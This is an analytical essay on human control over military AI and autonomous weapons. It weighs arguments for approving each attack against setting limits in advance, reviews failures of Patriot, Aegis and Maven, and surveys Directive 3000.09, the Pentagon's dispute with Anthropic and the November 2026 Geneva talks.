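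If convention matters, so does public opinion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, though respondents did not reject military AI in general. This is evidence of a widely shared reaction, but such reactions can change as people get used to a technology.

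The argument applies less to a gun that shoots at missiles, so the ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest. It also implies that a person approving a target must do more than click a button. An officer who listens to a voice only to check that the target is male, as one of +972 Magazine's sources described, has hardly considered the target as a person.

### Attacks that leave no time

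The clearest argument against requiring human approval comes from missile defence. If 30 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, one operator can approve eight shots. Four operators could in theory deal with all 30 missiles, but only if they divided the targets perfectly and never hesitated. Hawley, who accepts automation for such attacks, warns that operators who trust it too little can also cause a failure.

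A similar problem arises when a weapon loses radio contact with its operator, because the operator can no longer give approval. Sparrow notes that a submarine in combat must avoid transmitting, and that an enemy would probably attack communication satellites early in a major war.

Some designers suggest that a weapon should refer only doubtful cases to a person. Sparrow objects that recognising a doubtful case requires the same judgement as resolving it. Software can report low confidence, but image-recognition programs have also assigned high confidence to meaningless pictures. The person who takes over may also be unprepared. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, Igor Cherepinsky, an engineer at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, said designers return control to people when they "don't know how to do something", even if those people may have no chance of success. On Air France Flight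 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after the airspeed sensors froze. The surprised crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Delay can cost lives in slower attacks as well. Let e be the chance that a target is wrong, c the chance that a check reveals this, and D the number of civilians whom a wrongful strike would kill. Let h be the chance that a real target kills people during the check, and L the number it would kill. Ignoring correct targets that reviewers reject, and treating all lives alike, a check saves lives on average if

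e × c × D > (1 − e) × h × L

With invented values of e = 5 per cent, c = 60 per cent and D = 10, the left side is 0.3 lives. If the target is a rocket launcher with a 10 per cent chance of killing two people during the check, the right side is 0.19, so the check is worthwhile. If the launcher is about to fire and the chance rises to 50 per cent, the right side is 0.95, and the check loses more lives than it saves on average. For an empty headquarters that poses no immediate threat, the right side is close to zero.

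These arguments therefore apply to urgent defence and mobile weapons, but barely to buildings that an army has spent weeks planning to bomb. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that militaries may need to design autonomous systems to work at human speed. Attackers can accept that speed when they control the pace, but a ship's crew under missile attack cannot.

### Fear, anger and fatigue

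Arkin's case for autonomous weapons starts with why soldiers kill unlawfully: they want revenge for dead comrades, have learned to despise the enemy, or are young, frightened and poorly led. A robot has no such emotions and does not need to protect itself, so it can wait to fire until it is more certain. It might also avoid "scenario fulfillment", which may have affected the crew of the Vincennes. Arkin argues that if robots obeyed the law of war better than soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use them.

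Sparrow agrees that soldiers often fall short, but he rejects their failures as the standard for judging machines. An officer who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow argues that an army likewise may not deploy a machine that it expects to break the rules, even if soldiers would break them more often. He also rejects the claim that civilians would consent to robots because they fear soldiers more, since people who must choose between two threats are not consenting freely. If the machine would kill fewer people, following Sparrow's position would mean more deaths, and many readers will find Arkin more persuasive on this point.

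But the evidence for that premise is thin. Arkin described a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation, and called the work "baby-steps". He expected robots to outperform soldiers eventually, but "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium until the robots met international standards. In a later article, Arkin proposed restricting the robots to narrow missions, such as countering snipers or guarding the demilitarised zone, and to high-intensity wars between states.

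Some of the advantages he lists also do not require autonomy. The operator of a remotely controlled vehicle is not in danger either and can wait for a better view. And a machine without anger will still apply a vengeful commander's settings, because it cannot object to them. In Gaza, officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold under pressure for more targets.

### Supervisors who absorb the blame

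The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can get most of the blame when the system fails. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control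 room and that managers had skimped on maintenance.

The Patriot tactical director, for whom an Army board recommended a reprimand, was in a similar position. According to Gbele, an internal American report called the Minab strike a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". That may be accurate, but it draws attention away from whoever built a process that let an old record through.

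Ben Green (2022) makes a related argument about civilian government, based on 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to perform the required oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt faulty systems that they might otherwise have had to defend. Hawley saw something similar in air defence, where officials claimed "positive human control" even if this meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

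The reply to both is that they criticise a pretence of control. Green would still require an agency to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain democratic approval before adopting it. Secrecy would make democratic approval harder for a military, though a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector could review the evidence in private.

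### Which arguments support which form of control

| Argument | Approval of each attack | Control through limits |
|---|---|---|
| People notice unexpected context | For, if they have information the machine lacks | For, by keeping weapons out of confusing places |
| The law requires judgement | For, where civilians may be near | Enough if one assessment stays valid throughout |
| Someone must answer for a death | Weakly for, since the approver may not be the one at fault | For, if the weapon is predictable |
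| A machine should not decide to kill a person | For, if the approver considers the individual | Satisfied only by a ban on targeting people |
| Some attacks leave no time, and delay costs lives | Against, in urgent defence | For |
| People kill from fear or anger | Weakly against | For, since machines do best in narrow missions |
| Supervisors absorb blame or legitimise bad systems | Against, unless tests show that they catch errors | For, if somebody tests the limits too |

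None of the arguments against human control is a good argument against limits on autonomous systems. The main objection to limits is that they waste the technology. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) presents it as a paradox that a military would deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to satisfy a requirement for control, and proposes replacing the idea of control with that of command. But militaries restrict all powerful weapons, and an autonomous drone confined to one valley for an hour can still search without a radio link.

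Limits can also be as meaningless as a nominal approval, as when a commander allows attacks on any vehicle in a province for a month. This is why Grounded Curiosity argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. Someone has to choose the limits for a specific attack, knowing who is in the area at the time.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University compared two systems that have nearly the same automatic functions but that the military services used very differently. Their comparison is one of the few attempts to isolate how an organisation contributes to human control.

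Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On Aegis, the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they could do this by hand even in an automatic mode. The hardware therefore does not determine how much control people have, and an inspector who looked only at the available modes would miss most of the difference in human control between the two systems.

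Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Vincennes shootdown that neither the Army's approach with Patriot nor the Navy's with Aegis is fail-safe. A month after they published, another Aegis ship, the Gettysburg, shot down an American jet. These cases do not establish which approach is safer, because nobody has counted how many radar tracks each service identified correctly and the crews faced different tasks.

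The three researchers also write that Aegis on the Vincennes had identified the airliner as civilian, but the official investigation does not support this claim. This makes the case weaker evidence that a bias towards human judgement caused the error. One of the researchers was on assignment to the Pentagon by the time the paper was published, though the paper criticises both services.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of policy as the technology changes. Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army added checks before a Patriot launch and taught trainees to question the computer's labels, but did not substantially lengthen their training.

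### Conditions that an inspector can check

The accidents, experiments and arguments suggest five conditions for an effective human check. Any of these conditions can go unmet even when a person is formally in the loop.

The reviewer needs at least one source of information that the program did not use. An inspector can test this by inserting an outdated target into an exercise and checking whether any information available to the reviewer would show that the target is outdated.

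Whether reviewers have enough time depends on staffing as well as speed. If trained reviewers need 20 minutes per target to find most planted errors, reviewing 100 targets a day takes about 33 hours of work, or five people working seven hours each. An inspector can compare that staffing level with the duty roster, and the 20 minutes with the recorded duration of each approval. A missile attack may leave too little time for review however many people are on duty, in which case human control must come from limits set on the system in advance.

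Authority to refuse means that a reviewer can stop an attack without needing permission or being punished. An inspector can roughly test for it by checking how often reviewers refuse. Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong and reviewers should catch half of these, and so refuse 5 per cent of all recommendations. The chance of no refusals in 60 recommendations is then 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 per cent. If a unit has refused nothing, an inspector should suspect that its reviewers cannot refuse or are afraid to, though its program may be exceptionally good.

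Training has to include the system's failures. Hawley wants crews to practise "tough cases" and to learn from experience when to trust the machine. An inspector can test a crew by showing them unfamiliar kinds of false tracks and counting how many they catch. The extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are hard to reproduce in a simulator.

Finally, the data must be current. Every target entry should show when someone last checked it against new evidence, and software can block approval if that date is too old or an alert is still open. The inspector then needs to check only how often, and why, officers override the block.

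A human check works only when all of these conditions hold, so a high average across them is not enough. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for human control based on how well a state can understand, predict, override and audit a system, and on whether it has time to intervene. Time gets an illustrative weight of only 0.10, so in a simple weighted sum, a system that left no time to intervene could still score 0.90 out of 1. If each of the five conditions holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

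The same questions apply to a commander who sets limits instead of approving attacks. The commander needs recent information about civilians in the area, time to plan, the right to refuse the mission, and experience of how the weapon fails. The commander also needs a way to end the operation. A drone cut off by jamming cannot receive an order to stop, so it needs a timer that disarms it when the commander's assessment expires. An inspector can test the timer before launch.

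## The rules that states have adopted and refused

A timer that disarms a drone when its commander's assessment expires would fit a rule the United States already has. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

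### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's main requirement is that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the 2023 edition kept this phrase, and American officials have made it a central part of their position at the UN.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy tanks in one valley for an hour may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then selects each tank to attack. The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 edition and co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments (Breaking Defense, 2023).

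The directive is more specific about testing, and requires developers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The operator's display must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator and the system each perform. Relevant staff must be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources.

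An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials twice. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets starts the process over.

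Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, need no senior review. Nor do supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The exemptions also cover supervised weapons that protect drones, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include jamming. All of these must still meet the rules on testing and human judgement.

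The exemption for local defence covers the Phalanx gun and probably Patriot's automatic mode, so the kinds of weapon with the best-documented accidents can go without the senior review. The exemption depends on the targets a weapon is intended to attack. Patriot's automatic mode was intended for missiles, but in 2003 the system treated aircraft as missiles. A reviewer who asked only about the intended target would have missed this danger.

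The directive also binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in American drone attacks, or to police and border agencies.

A separate Pentagon memo from 2021 sets out six principles for "responsible AI" that also cover software that identifies targets or supports decisions, but they are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the October 2026 review by Congress's audit office, told KJZZ, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". Four of the ten officials her team surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the principles. The Pentagon division that teaches the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

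### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI and requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon would meet that definition if a person could watch it and stop it, even if that person approved nothing in advance.

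Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worried that a hurried revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would endanger American and allied troops. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risk if the new policy sped up weapons delivery, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) first reported the letter.

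No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. It published both earlier editions of the directive, so keeping a new one secret would break with its practice. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to American policy, though it may have been replaced.

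Other preparations are moving faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the April targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg described in the article carried by NDTV, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not provide them.

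Some members of Congress want to put the rules into law, where a defence secretary could not change them alone. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require the senior review by law and specify what human judgement involves. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each target it selected.

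The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the kind of count that was missing after the Patriot shootdowns. But the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would check whether systems work in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

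The House committee's version directs the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the details to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate's stricter text would survive.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had barred the Pentagon from using them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed these restrictions.

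The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, the Pentagon had never done this to an American company. Other government contractors began to reconsider their contracts with Anthropic. By mid-March Anthropic had sued. The Pentagon was still using Claude but planned to phase it out over six months.

The two positions conflict because American policy permits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes a use that Anthropic had ruled out. The two sides also disagreed about who should decide. An elected government answers to voters for how it fights and has good reason not to depend on a supplier that could withdraw a tool during a war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues on similar grounds that the military should own the software that coordinates its weapons, to insulate itself from the decisions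 of chief executives.

On the other hand, a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and companies normally don't have to sell a product for a purpose they consider unsafe. But a limit in a contract is a weak safeguard, because it covers only one supplier's product and the military can buy from a competitor.

In June, Trump's memorandum made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. The agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic.

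The terms of the dispute left some questions open. Just Security notes that the directive's contested definitions had become part of the dispute. More importantly, Anthropic's limit on weapons concerned full autonomy, so using Claude to help rank targets for an officer to approve would not clearly have breached it.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

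Before the conference, a group of government experts had agreed on what Human Rights Watch and its partners call "elements for an instrument", but had not settled whether the instrument should be binding. The group's 2024 working text described the weapons as systems that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. It also called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. That wording is close to the American "appropriate levels", and it also does not specify how much human control is appropriate.

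Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict such weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, which relied on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Governments that resist new rules generally argue that the existing law of war is enough.

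The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled during the week. The compromise came after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. It gives the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

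Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She told reporters that the path to one "is still open", according to Anews. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity by not agreeing to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Both assessments are fair. The experts now have a mandate to develop a text and a date by which to recommend its form, which is more than another open-ended discussion. But the governments that refused a binding mandate in 2026 can do the same to a binding protocol in 2028.

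States that want a treaty can also pursue one through the UN General Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. That is about 84 per cent of the UN's 193 members and more countries than belong to the convention. Not all of them necessarily want a binding treaty now. Anews reported that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 states in Geneva that expressed support for one.

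The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, so no single state could veto them. The treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel could stay out. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines accepted this limit in the 1990s. After the convention's members agreed only on restrictions, the ban's supporters negotiated a separate treaty elsewhere, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence countries outside it, but it could not compel those with the most advanced weapons to change them.

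### Nuclear weapons

States have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement was political and did not provide for inspections or define control. It is still significant because the two governments agree on little else in this field and neither gave up a capability it was known to want.

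American policy has since become less clear. A Biden-era framework from October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. In June 2026, Trump rescinded the memorandum behind that framework "and associated guidance". The ban has presumably lapsed, unless the classified annex that Trump ordered or other Pentagon rules preserve it. The rescission does not mean that anyone plans to automate a launch.

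The Senate committee's draft would forbid by law the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. But Liang notes that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

Neither the 2024 statement nor the Senate's ban would have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. People already controlled the decision, and the danger came from false data on their screens. Both rules would still allow a system in which a president must decide within ten minutes based on an AI system's warning. They might also allow Perimeter, if former Soviet officers are right that a few people in a bunker had to approve the launch. Rules that required warnings from two kinds of sensor, or more time before any response, would address false alarms more directly.

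### How the rules fit the documented failures

Most of these rules apply only to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They cover Patriot's automatic mode but not the programs that reportedly influenced the bombing in Gaza and the strike on the school in Minab.

| | Patriot in automatic mode | Lavender | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covered, but probably exempt from senior review | Not covered; an American equivalent would probably fall outside too | Probably outside, because it recommends and people approve |
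| Geneva mandate | Probably within its subject, but no rules exist yet | Outside if people approve each strike | Outside if people approve each strike |
| Senate committee's draft | Covered | Foreign; might cover an American equivalent | Possibly covered, because the draft also deals with military AI |
| Law of war | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The directive was issued after the Patriot failures of 2003, but several of its provisions address what went wrong. The tactical director who ordered launchers to ready status apparently did not realise that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the directive requires clear feedback on a system's status. It also requires realistic tests, but these help only if someone can stop a weapon that fails them. The Army tested Patriot before and after the war, and the officials who released the revised software to units mostly ignored the results.

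The same provisions would have been useful for software that the directive does not cover. Some staff at US Central Command believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence, but its maker says that identifying such deficiencies is not its responsibility. A display required to show which checks the program performs and which people must perform could have exposed this misunderstanding before the strike on Minab.

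Israeli officers reportedly changed both Lavender's threshold and its definition of a Hamas operative during the war. Under the American rule on modified weapons, a comparable change to an autonomous weapon's intended targets could require a new senior review. If a program only recommends targets, a team could make such a change in an afternoon without that review.

CSIS argues that the directive's definition should extend from drones and missiles to the software that commands them, but its proposal is ambiguous about whether this would include Maven. The formal definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still exclude Maven as officials described its use against Iran. CSIS also claims that the directive would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a death, which could include Maven. The choice between these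 two versions became more pressing in March 2026, when the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme of record, giving it a more permanent place in American operations.

A definition based on human approval also creates a bad incentive. An army can keep a program outside the rules by having an officer approve each recommendation, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on it and checks only that the target is male. The rules would then restrict a drone that searches an empty stretch of sea more than a program that proposes thousands of homes as targets.

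A rule could apply only to software that nominates or ranks specific people or places for attack. Covering every program that informs an attack would be too broad, because it would include maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets. Operators would have to test the software on cases with known answers, record each change of threshold and let inspectors test the people who review its output. States could adopt this rule without a ban or a new theory of autonomy, and the directive already requires testing and auditable data sources for weapons.

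The law of war, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, applies to all of these systems. The UN mission on Iran relied on that duty when it examined the Minab strike. It could reach its finding only after the children had died, and it had no power to obtain Maven's records.
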